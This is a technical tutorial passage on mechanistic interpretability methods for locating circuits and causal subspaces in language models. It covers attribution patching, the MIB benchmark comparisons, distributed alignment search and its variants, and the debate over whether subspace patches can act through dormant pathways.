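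The estimates can also be used to check a staged search with little compute. In the earlier example, the heads' signed estimates add up to 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 2.9. A layer with a small net effect but a large absolute total is worth searching head by head.

### Repairing the estimate

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head scores one token 10 points above the only alternative, and patching the query drops that token to 2 points below it. The token's attention weight falls from almost 1 to 0.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point.

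They solve this for queries and keys by calculating the new attention weights exactly, which takes only a dot product and a softmax, without running the rest of the model. They then use the gradient only to estimate how the change in weights affects the output.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the true effects are 2.0 and −1.5, a modest error in estimating the second can bring the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer instead of a single pass, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation reveals the direct effect. They also patch random sets of the remaining components to bound the probability that an important one is still missing.

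Integrated gradients address curvature more generally by averaging gradients at several points between the source and base inputs, instead of using only the gradient on the base run. In the saturated head, five evenly spaced points would give the following result.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.0005 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.72 |
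| Exact weights | −0.88 |

When applied to edges, this method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). One version interpolates the input embeddings and takes five backward passes for five steps. Another interpolates the activations of each layer in turn, which multiplies the number of backward passes by the number of layers.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but treats LayerNorm's rescaling factor and the attention weights as constants, and replaces the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. Using the ratio avoids the near-zero slopes in the nonlinearity's flat regions. But because the attention weights are held constant, no attribution passes through queries and keys, so RelP can miss components that mainly direct attention.

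### How the methods compare on MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its circuit-localisation track has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Each method ranks the edges or nodes. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then computes each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

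- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher scores are better.
- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC (easy), Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
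| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

In Mueller and colleagues' 2025 comparison, EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best overall. Exact patching did much worse than its own approximation on Qwen, which they suggest may be because they could run it on fewer prompts. Exact patching also measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when thousands of edges change together.

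Another test used a model the researchers had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured how well each method's ranking separated the true edges from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exact patching scored 0.28, edge attribution patching 0.73, and the more compute-intensive version of EAP-IG 0.81.

Nodes score low partly because of how the benchmark measures size. It counts each included node as all of that node's outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole nodes can't be as small as one made of selected edges.

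Arora and colleagues, whose neuron circuits relied on RelP, also tested it on MIB with Llama 3.1 and found that it worked well for edges. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) later reported weaker results for whole heads and MLPs. RelP's average CPR was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for ordinary attribution patching and 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. Restoring the gradient through queries and keys raised RelP's score to 0.85. AttnLRP, a related method that also passes credit through queries and keys, scored 1.32 with a single backward pass.

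In the same comparison, the repairs by Kramár and colleagues brought little benefit. The repaired method scored within 0.03 of the unrepaired one in all eight cases with results for both, and it took at least ten times as much compute. The comparison is only a partial test of the repairs, because the benchmark's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, while the repair for saturated attention applies to patches of queries and keys.

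### Matryoshka attribution

A learned mask currently leads on MIB. Researchers usually have to train a separate mask for each circuit size. Matryoshka attribution instead learns a single ranking of components that works for all sizes, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Every component has a score, and each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a random number k, the size of the circuit for this step.
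2. Shift all the scores by the same amount and convert them to weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k.
3. Run the base prompt, setting each component to a mixture of its own value and its value on the source prompt. A weight of 1 keeps its own value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Adjust the scores to make the base prompt's answer more likely.

The first step of training is equivalent, on average, to a form of integrated gradients. Later steps measure each component while many others are partly patched, so the scores can also reflect interactions between components. Ranking heads and MLPs took 500 training steps with one backward pass each, and ranking edges took 5,000 steps.

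On the benchmark's hidden test set, the edge version had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits produce, on average, more than five times the full model's logit difference, probably because they leave out components that reduce it. CMD can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so these circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random edges. The method is therefore very good at finding components that favour the answer, but this score isn't evidence that the circuits describe how the model normally behaves.

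Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits. So they also measured how often the circuit scores the right answer above the counterfactual one, giving small circuits more weight. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution averaged 0.48 for heads and MLPs, barely above the 0.47 for integrated gradients with ten steps.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD is flawed too, because it penalises methods for correctly identifying components with negative effects. Such components rank highly by absolute score, so they enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. Anyone using the leaderboard must first decide whether they want only the components that support a behaviour or all those that affect it.

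The direction of patching also mattered in this comparison. The researchers patched heads and MLPs one at a time. Ranking them by how much damage corrupting each one did gave an average CPR of 1.15. Ranking them by how much restoring each one helped gave 0.28, about the same as a random ranking, since restoring one component rarely helps when everything else is still corrupted. Both rankings took between 63,000 and 144,000 runs per task.

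### Pruning heads and neurons together

Most of these searches stop at heads and whole MLPs. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) search several levels at once by training masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons. Each mask mixes the component's clean and corrupted values, and a penalty favours switching off as many components as possible. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

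On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method removed 76% of the heads, half the MLPs and 74% of the hidden neurons, and the remaining circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 96% of prompts. About 9,700 hidden neurons remained, far too many to inspect by hand. The circuit also matched the full model's output less closely (KL divergence 0.47) than a circuit found by edge pruning, which learns a mask over edges (0.17).

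| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Multi-level pruning | 350 seconds | 6 GB |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33 GB |

The memory figure for edge attribution patching is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset as one batch, so smaller batches should reduce it. Their own method also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

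Training the masks for all levels together may not solve the problem of cancelling effects. If two neurons in a block cancel each other out, switching off the whole block leaves the output unchanged and lowers the penalty, so training favours discarding both. The masks also don't show which of the remaining components exchange information.

Software for these searches may define a neuron differently from the experimenter. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that scores whole components or neurons, treats each entry of the MLP's output as a neuron by default, because this takes less computation and gives attention and MLP units the same number of dimensions. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output entries as hidden activations for a comparable circuit, so the toolkit's option to score hidden activations is probably worth the extra computation.

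## Learning a subspace to patch

An experimenter can patch heads and neurons one at a time, but can't try every direction because there are infinitely many. Even if every entry of a direction had to be 1 or −1, a 768-dimensional residual stream would have about 10^231 directions to try. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a random direction captures on average only 1/768 of the squared length of the difference between two runs' activations. The experimenter therefore has to compute a direction from data or train one.

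### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for testing whether a network works like a particular algorithm. DAS trains directions by patching along them and adjusting them.

1. Write a high-level causal model. This is a small program that solves the task and has named intermediate variables. For IOI, the program could check whether the repeated name comes first, then return the other name.
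2. Choose a variable in the program and sample pairs of base and source prompts.
3. Run the program on each base prompt, but set the variable to its value on the source prompt. The result is the pair's counterfactual label.
4. Choose a site in the network and a number of directions, k. Start with k random perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of P.
5. Run the network on both prompts, patch the base run along P, and compute the loss.
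6. Adjust P by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the network's weights fixed.
7. Repeat the last two steps over the training pairs, then test P on new pairs.

The patched state, h_patched, comes from the same formula as for every other unit. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

loss(P) = average over pairs of −log p(counterfactual label | base prompt, h_patched)

The score on the test pairs is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the counterfactual label.

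Geiger and colleagues write the patch as a rotation of the whole state, but only the k swapped directions affect the result, so Mueller and colleagues train just those. A gradient step can leave these directions no longer perpendicular. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* solves this by training an unconstrained matrix and using QR decomposition to convert its columns to perpendicular unit vectors before each patch.

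### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With true as 1 and false as 0, it works as follows:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The network answers "true" if the output is positive, which happens only when p and q are both true. To test whether the network represents p as a separate variable, suppose p is false and q is true in the base run, and both are true in the source run. Setting p to its source value should make the answer true, but patching the neuron h1 gives an output of −0.26, so the answer stays false.

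The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so p lies along a direction that mixes both neurons. In two dimensions, a direction is (cos θ, sin θ), so DAS only has to learn the angle θ. The table shows the network's output after patching along each of four directions. The correct answer is "true" for both pairs.

| θ | Base: p false, q true. Source: both true | Base: both true. Source: p true, q false |
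|---|---|---|
| 0° (neuron h1) | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

When training starts from 0°, the first pair increases the angle. Alone, it would increase the angle past 20°, because its output grows until 32.5°. The second pair prevents this, because by 30° the patch also carries over too much of q. The training pairs therefore have to vary more than the variable of interest. The first pair's effect past 20° also shows that the loss can favour directions with exaggerated effects.

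Over all 16 possible pairs, any angle between about 14° and 23° gives an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score doesn't identify the direction exactly. Patching the whole state does worse because it copies q as well as p. For example, if only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source, taking p from the source should give "true", but the whole-state patch gives "false".

### Choosing the site, the rank and the pairs

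DAS trains directions for one site at a time, so the experimenter has to repeat it for every candidate site. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains a separate direction at each candidate layer and token position. *PLOT* (2026) describes a full search for two variables in Gemma 2 2B, across 26 layers and ten subspace sizes. This takes 520 training runs, each with up to 100 passes through the data. Patching whole states first can reduce the number of runs by limiting the search to a few layers and positions. *PLOT* instead uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions, to choose a layer.

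The number of directions, or rank, depends on how many values the variable has. A yes-or-no variable needs only one direction, because two points always lie on a line. A variable with 20 unrelated values, such as names, may need up to 19. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies addition and subtraction in text and images, compared ranks of 16, 22 and 32. It uses 22, the smallest that kept at least 90% of rank 32's accuracy in all four conditions. A higher rank usually makes the training pairs easier to fit, but at full rank the patch replaces the whole state and no longer isolates the variable.

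The pairs determine which hypotheses the experiment can rule out. If the counterfactual label is always the source prompt's own answer, DAS can succeed with any direction that carries the answer, whatever the program's intermediate steps are. Comparing several programs is a stronger test. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for a program that checks each pair separately, but only 52% for one that stores the first object and leaves the rest to the last step. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73% for the first program, so the neurons were a poor basis for its variables.

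A high IIA doesn't prove that the network has computed the variable a subspace seems to represent. In a BERT model, Geiger and colleagues found 256 directions that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and could split it into representations of the two words, with an IIA of 98%. The subspace may therefore have held only the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The same test failed in the equality network, with an IIA of 51%, which suggests that this network does represent whether two objects match.

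### Testing on new pairs

A single direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 adjustable entries, and larger subspaces in larger models can have millions. DAS can therefore fit its training pairs without finding a subspace that works on new ones. The IIA figures for Geiger and colleagues' two experiments come from training data, so they are weaker evidence than the same scores on new pairs would be.

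*Beyond the Readout* splits its examples into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and forms pairs only within each part. This prevents the same prompt from appearing in both training and test pairs, which could happen if it split only the pairs. The experimenter should use the validation part, not the test part, to choose the layer and rank.

Another check is to run DAS on untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues did this with random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-entry input. A large state gives the optimiser more accidental structure to exploit. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* uses simpler controls, comparing each learned subspace with five random subspaces of the same rank and with the part of the state outside the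 learned subspace.

### Boundless DAS: learning the rank

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions along with the directions themselves. It rotates the whole state and gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable whose subspace starts at the first coordinate, the weight of coordinate i is approximately:

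m_i = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

h_patched = R⁻¹ [(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

Here R is the rotation, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, b is a learned boundary, and β is a temperature that falls during training. If b is 10 and β is 5, coordinate 5 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 15 has a weight of 0.27. If β falls to 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Early in training, every coordinate near the boundary contributes a little, so the gradient can move the boundary in either direction. For testing, the experimenter rounds the weights to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary subspace patch.

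Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if an amount of money was between two bounds. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four programs that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone couldn't distinguish between them.

| Variables in the program | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
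|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower and below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the bounds | 70% | 60% |
| The two bounds as one interval | 72% | 60% |

The results favour the first two programs, which check the amount against the bounds. The learned directions also worked in new settings. A subspace trained with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 95% when tested with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. When the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", IIA was still 83%.

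The control was Boundless DAS trained on a randomly initialised model of the same size. IIA for this model reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0% in the new settings. IIA in new settings was therefore a better test than IIA on prompts similar to those used in training.

The learned rank is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of dimensions a variable needs. The successful subspaces in Alpaca used 5% to 10% of the dimensions, or about 200 to 400, although a yes-or-no variable should need only one. Optimisation tends to leave harmless dimensions in the subspace unless the loss penalises them strongly.

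A large subspace can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in addition problems, in two versions of a model. The subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but patching them produced the counterfactual answer for only 1 of 64 new pairs in one version and 8 of 64 in the other. The model may still represent the carry, because a search for linear subspaces can miss a variable that is represented in a strongly nonlinear way, as Wu and colleagues note for their own method.

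Other variants divide the state among several variables. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) assigns each rotated coordinate either to one position in a sequence or to a group that the experimenter never patches, so the method also learns the size of each subspace.

### HyperDAS: learning the token position

DAS and Boundless DAS still need the experimenter to choose a token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the position for each pair of prompts, within a layer that the experimenter chooses.

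1. The second network reads a description such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on both prompts.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving each base token alone. With "Vienna is in" as the base and "I love Paris" as the source, it should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris".
3. It outputs a vector v that adapts a shared set of directions to the concept. Each direction is reflected by the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps the directions perpendicular.
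4. It patches the chosen tokens along these directions. If the patch works, the target model completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

During training, the scores can mix several source tokens, because gradient descent needs a smooth choice. Sun and colleagues force a one-to-one pairing for testing. They also penalise source tokens that pair strongly with several base tokens. Without this penalty, the network copied one source token into most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, the network blended all the source states together. Both solutions did well when tokens could be mixed but failed with one-to-one pairing.

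The second network could also do well in training without isolating the concept. In some training cases, the prompt asks about a different attribute, so the patch should leave the answer unchanged. The network could learn to compare the description with the question and patch only when they match. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hid the relevant part of the base prompt from the network.

HyperDAS was tested in Llama 3 8B on attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. The score was the average of how often patching changed the chosen attribute and how often it left the others unchanged. HyperDAS averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for a version of DAS that always patched the entity's last token. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much compute to train for one attribute.

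The positions HyperDAS chose are harder to interpret. For most three-token city names, it read the attribute from the last token in the source prompt but wrote it to the second-last token in the base prompt. If the positions showed where the model stores an attribute, HyperDAS should read and write at the same one. Forcing it to treat both prompts alike lowered the average score to 76.9%, though almost all of the drop came from verbs. In layer 29, HyperDAS also often wrote to punctuation in structured text. The positions it chose may just be places where a patch works well.

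HyperDAS chooses the token position automatically, but the researcher still has to choose the hypothesis. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that DAS and its main extensions all take their training targets from a high-level model that can be run.

### Directions found without patching

An experimenter can also compute a direction from saved activations and then patch along it. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares several ways to compute the direction. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations for two classes of prompt, such as prompts with singular subjects and prompts with plural subjects.

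| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ₁ − μ₂ |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier trained to predict the class |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where Σ is the covariance within a class |
| First principal component | The direction in which the states vary most |

The experimenter scales the result to length 1 and uses it as the single column of P. Tanyel and Ayvaz group methods by what they optimise, separating these methods, which are fitted to the states, from DAS, which is fitted to the effect of the patch. A probe and DAS both use labels, but only DAS uses information about what the rest of the model does with the direction.

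Principal component analysis and probing can find directions that the model doesn't use. The first principal component may describe a sentence's topic or length rather than its grammatical number. A probe can rely on any difference between the classes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features a probe weighted most and the features that affected the model's behaviour. Changing features that only the probe relied on altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

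Linear discriminant analysis can also choose a direction along which patching barely changes the state. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in one entry and 0.2 in another, with variances of 1 and 0.001. The formula gives (2, 200), so the direction lies almost entirely along the second entry. That entry separates the classes reliably, but a patch along this direction changes the state by only about 0.2. This may help explain why the method barely beat random directions in *CausalGym*.

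Arora, Jurafsky and Potts tested all the methods on 29 grammar tasks, each with 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs. In the largest model, DAS shifted the log odds by an average of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the probe, 2.91 for the difference of means and 1.81 for the first principal component.

They then repeated the training with arbitrary labels, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". The model has no mechanism that links these words to the classes, so success on this task measures how well a method can force an output. After subtracting this effect, the probe scored 3.79 and DAS 2.48. Much of the advantage of DAS therefore came from its access to the model's output during training. A direction found without that access often has a smaller effect, but that effect is less likely to be a product of the optimiser.

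The direction to patch can also be computed from a gradient. Makelov and colleagues knew from the IOI circuit that the name mover heads choose between the two names by attending to one of them, so they computed the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that would most shift this attention. Patching along it made the model give the wrong name in 45.1% of cases, compared with 74.8% for a DAS direction at the same site. The gradient method requires knowledge of the circuit, but the direction's link to the circuit makes the result easier to interpret.

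### Name position in IOI, site by site

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to trace the position of the repeated name (first or second in the opening clause) through GPT-2 Small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers in later layers. If the base prompt begins "Mary and John" and repeats "John", the right answer is "Mary". Patching in the opposite position should make the model answer "John".

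They trained one direction at each site on 200 pairs from two sentence templates, then tested it on a third template. Training took less than a minute per direction on one GPU. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at the last token, with layers numbered from zero.

| Site | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 7 | 11% |
| Attention output of layer 8 | 48% |
| MLP activations of layer 8 | 4% |
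| Residual stream after layer 8 | 70% |
| Residual stream after layer 9 | 44% |
| Residual stream after layer 10 | 4% |

Most of the position information therefore arrives through attention in layer 8. The residual stream scores higher than the attention output because it also contains what layer 7 added. IIA falls again after layer 9, which makes sense because the name movers have started using the position to copy a name. Once they have copied it, changing the position has little effect on the answer.

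The information didn't seem to be available at earlier tokens. Patching a single direction across the combined states of all 16 earlier positions at layer 7 gave an IIA of only 3%.

Wu and colleagues also tried Boundless DAS. In the residual stream after layer 8, it reached an IIA of 61%, slightly lower than the single direction did. In the combined head outputs of layer 8, it kept about 114 of the 768 dimensions (14.9%) but did not improve IIA over one direction. This supports treating the number of dimensions it keeps as an upper limit on the number needed.

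### When the unit is too small

Wu and colleagues then trained a direction within the output of each head in layer 8. IIA was 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, which belong to the IOI circuit.

To find out which heads mattered, Wu and colleagues joined the outputs of 11 heads into one vector, trained a new direction in it, and repeated this with each head left out in turn. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered IIA most, in agreement with the circuit. They then started with head 6 and added the others in order of importance. IIA was 0% with head 6 alone and less than 20% with heads 6 and 10 together. They concluded that all the heads are needed to carry the full position information.

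Part of this pattern probably comes from the metric. IIA counts a patch only if it changes the model's top answer. The logit difference in favour of the right name averages about 3.5, so a patch that lowers it by 2 usually counts as a complete failure. As a made-up example, if heads 6 and 10 each lowered the difference by 1.4 and the other ten heads lowered it by 0.1 each, patching both main heads would lower it by 2.8, which isn't enough to change the answer on an average prompt. Patching all twelve would lower it by 3.8 and change the answer. The two main heads would supply about three quarters of the effect but score zero, whether patched alone or together.

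Wang and colleagues' earlier results fit this explanation. Patching the four S-inhibition heads, including 6 and 10 in layer 8, reversed the model's average preference between the names. A few heads can therefore carry most of the signal, even if no single head can change the answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because three components that each move it halfway could together easily change the answer.

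The same thing happened with the name itself. Head 9 in layer 9 is the strongest name mover, but a 20-dimensional subspace of its output gave an IIA of 0%. Wu and colleagues had to combine up to 11 heads to get close to the whole layer's score.

An IIA of zero at a small site therefore doesn't show that the site lacks the variable. The experimenter should also measure the logit difference and try a direction that spans several heads. Patching along such a direction still copies only one number, but that number is a weighted sum over all the heads' outputs. However, a larger site gives the optimiser more ways to change the answer, including some that the model doesn't normally use.

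## How a subspace patch can act through a dormant pathway

DAS favours any direction whose patch produces the counterfactual answer, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed how such a patch can work even inside a component that seems to play no part in the task. They call this an interpretability illusion, but Wu and colleagues reject that label.

### Variation from one direction, effect from another

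A patch along a direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along it and later layers respond to a change along it. A single direction can get these two properties from two unrelated sources, which Makelov and colleagues define as follows:

- Along a disconnected direction, no change of any size affects the output.
- Along a dormant direction, patching in values from ordinary inputs hardly affects the output, but some other values would change it substantially.

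Patching either one alone does little. But suppose d is a disconnected direction along which the two runs differ by an amount D, and m is a dormant direction along which they don't differ at all. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Now patch along an equal mixture of the two, v = (d + m)/√2:

v · (h_source − h_base) = D/√2

h_patched = h_base + (D/√2) v = h_base + (D/2) d + (D/2) m

Nothing downstream responds to the change along d, so any effect of the patch comes from the change along m. That effect can be large, even though the source and base runs have the same value along m, because the patch turns their difference along d into a change along m.

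Other mixtures of d and m have a smaller effect. If v is cos α · d + sin α · m, the change along m is D cos α sin α. This peaks at D/2 when α is 45 degrees and falls to D/4 at 15 or 75 degrees. An optimiser that maximises the effect should therefore find a direction with roughly equal parts of d and m.

The effect disappears if the experimenter patches d and m together as a two-dimensional subspace. Each direction then receives only its own difference, which is D along d and zero along m.

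### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input. It multiplies a number x by w1 = (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state (x, 0, x), then takes the dot product with w2 = (0, 2, 1), which gives 2 × 0 + x = x.

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second unit is dormant. Its output weight is 2, but its value is 0 for every input.

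Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has length 4/√2, so it is the vector (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source input.

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
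| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The same thing happens with any original input x and source input x′. The patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′. Patching the third unit or the whole state gives the same output, so the three patches can't be distinguished by their outputs alone.

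The two patches act differently inside the network. After the patch along v, the third unit still holds the base value of 1 and contributes 1 to the output. The other 4 comes through the second unit, which the patch sets to 2, a value no input could give it. The output matches the source input only because the second unit's output weight happens to be 2. With a weight of 1, the patched output would be 3, and with a weight of 4 it would be 9. The unpatched network would return its input with any of these weights, so the size of the patch's effect is no evidence of how the network normally works.

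### Why MLP layers are vulnerable

In GPT-2 Small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 entries, so its output can depend on at most 768 independent directions. The remaining directions, at least 2,304 or three quarters of the total, form the matrix's nullspace, and changes along them leave the MLP's output unchanged. They are all disconnected, because the neurons affect the rest of the model only through this matrix.

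The mechanism also needs one of these directions to differ between the two prompts. Suppose an attention head in an early layer writes a feature to the residual stream, and a head in a later layer reads it. An MLP between them also takes the stream as input, so the feature reaches its neurons. The MLP's nonlinearity could destroy this information, but it seems to preserve most of it.

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by shifting residual-stream vectors forwards or backwards along a random direction. They then trained a classifier to tell which way each vector had moved from the MLP's activations. It was right 87% of the time when the shift was 1% of the vector's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%. They also found that the geometry of activations before the nonlinearity predicted the geometry of their nullspace part afterwards well in every layer except the first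 (r² of about 0.8 or more). So if a feature separates two groups of prompts in the residual stream, it probably also separates them in the nullspace.

The dormant direction is easier to find. The output matrix has full rank, so for any direction in the residual stream, some combination of neuron activations would write along it. That includes the direction the later head reads, even if the neurons never produce this combination during the task.

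An MLP can therefore supply both ingredients simply because it lies between two components that communicate. The real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, much as the third unit kept its value in the toy network. The patch makes the MLP add a second signal to the real one.

### The name-position experiment

On the IOI task, the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small is in such a place, between the S-inhibition heads that write the repeated name's position and the name mover heads that read it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP.

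Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden activations at the last token, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The two prompts in each test pair differed only in the order of the first two names. For example, the base prompt might be "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", while the source prompt has "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John". A patch that transfers only the position of the repeated name should make the model answer "John", although the correct answer to both prompts is "Mary".

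They measured success by the fractional drop in logit difference:

fractional drop = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A drop of 0% means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a drop above 100% means that the wrong name now has a higher logit than the right one. A negative drop means that the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. The average logit difference on the test prompts was about 3.3, so a drop of 46.7% would leave it at about 1.8.

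The table also gives the share of patches that changed the model's prediction to the wrong name. For the MLP, the "part read" is the part of the direction that changes the MLP's output, and the "part ignored" lies in the output matrix's nullspace. For the residual stream, the split depends on which part of the direction affects the name movers' queries.

| What the patch replaces | Fractional drop | Predictions changed |
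|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its part ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the reduction depended on the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5%. The residual direction lost less than a tenth of its effect in the equivalent test.

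Patching the MLP direction changed the model's prediction only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues, in their response to the experiment, regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had put more weight on the logit difference, because the position signal is spread over several heads and patching any single component may not change the answer.

### Further tests of the MLP direction

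The direction's composition matches the derivation well. The ignored part has a length of about 0.65 and the read part about 0.75, close to the 0.71 that each would have in an equal mixture. When Makelov and colleagues projected the activations for many prompts onto the two parts, the ignored part separated the two name orders much more clearly. The read part isn't completely dormant, because it has some effect by itself. If the model responds roughly linearly, the drops of 46.7% and 13.5% imply that the prompts differ about six times as much along the ignored part as along the read part.

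Without a patch, the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention depended only weakly on the order of the names. With the patch, the difference between the two orders was large and had the opposite sign. The patch therefore makes the MLP send a position signal that it doesn't normally send.

Overfitting to the training sentences doesn't explain the result, because the test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that didn't appear in training. DAS has 3,072 entries to adjust, so it can overfit, and it did when it was trained on only two names and a single template. Even then, it didn't find strong directions in layers far from those that handle the position signal.

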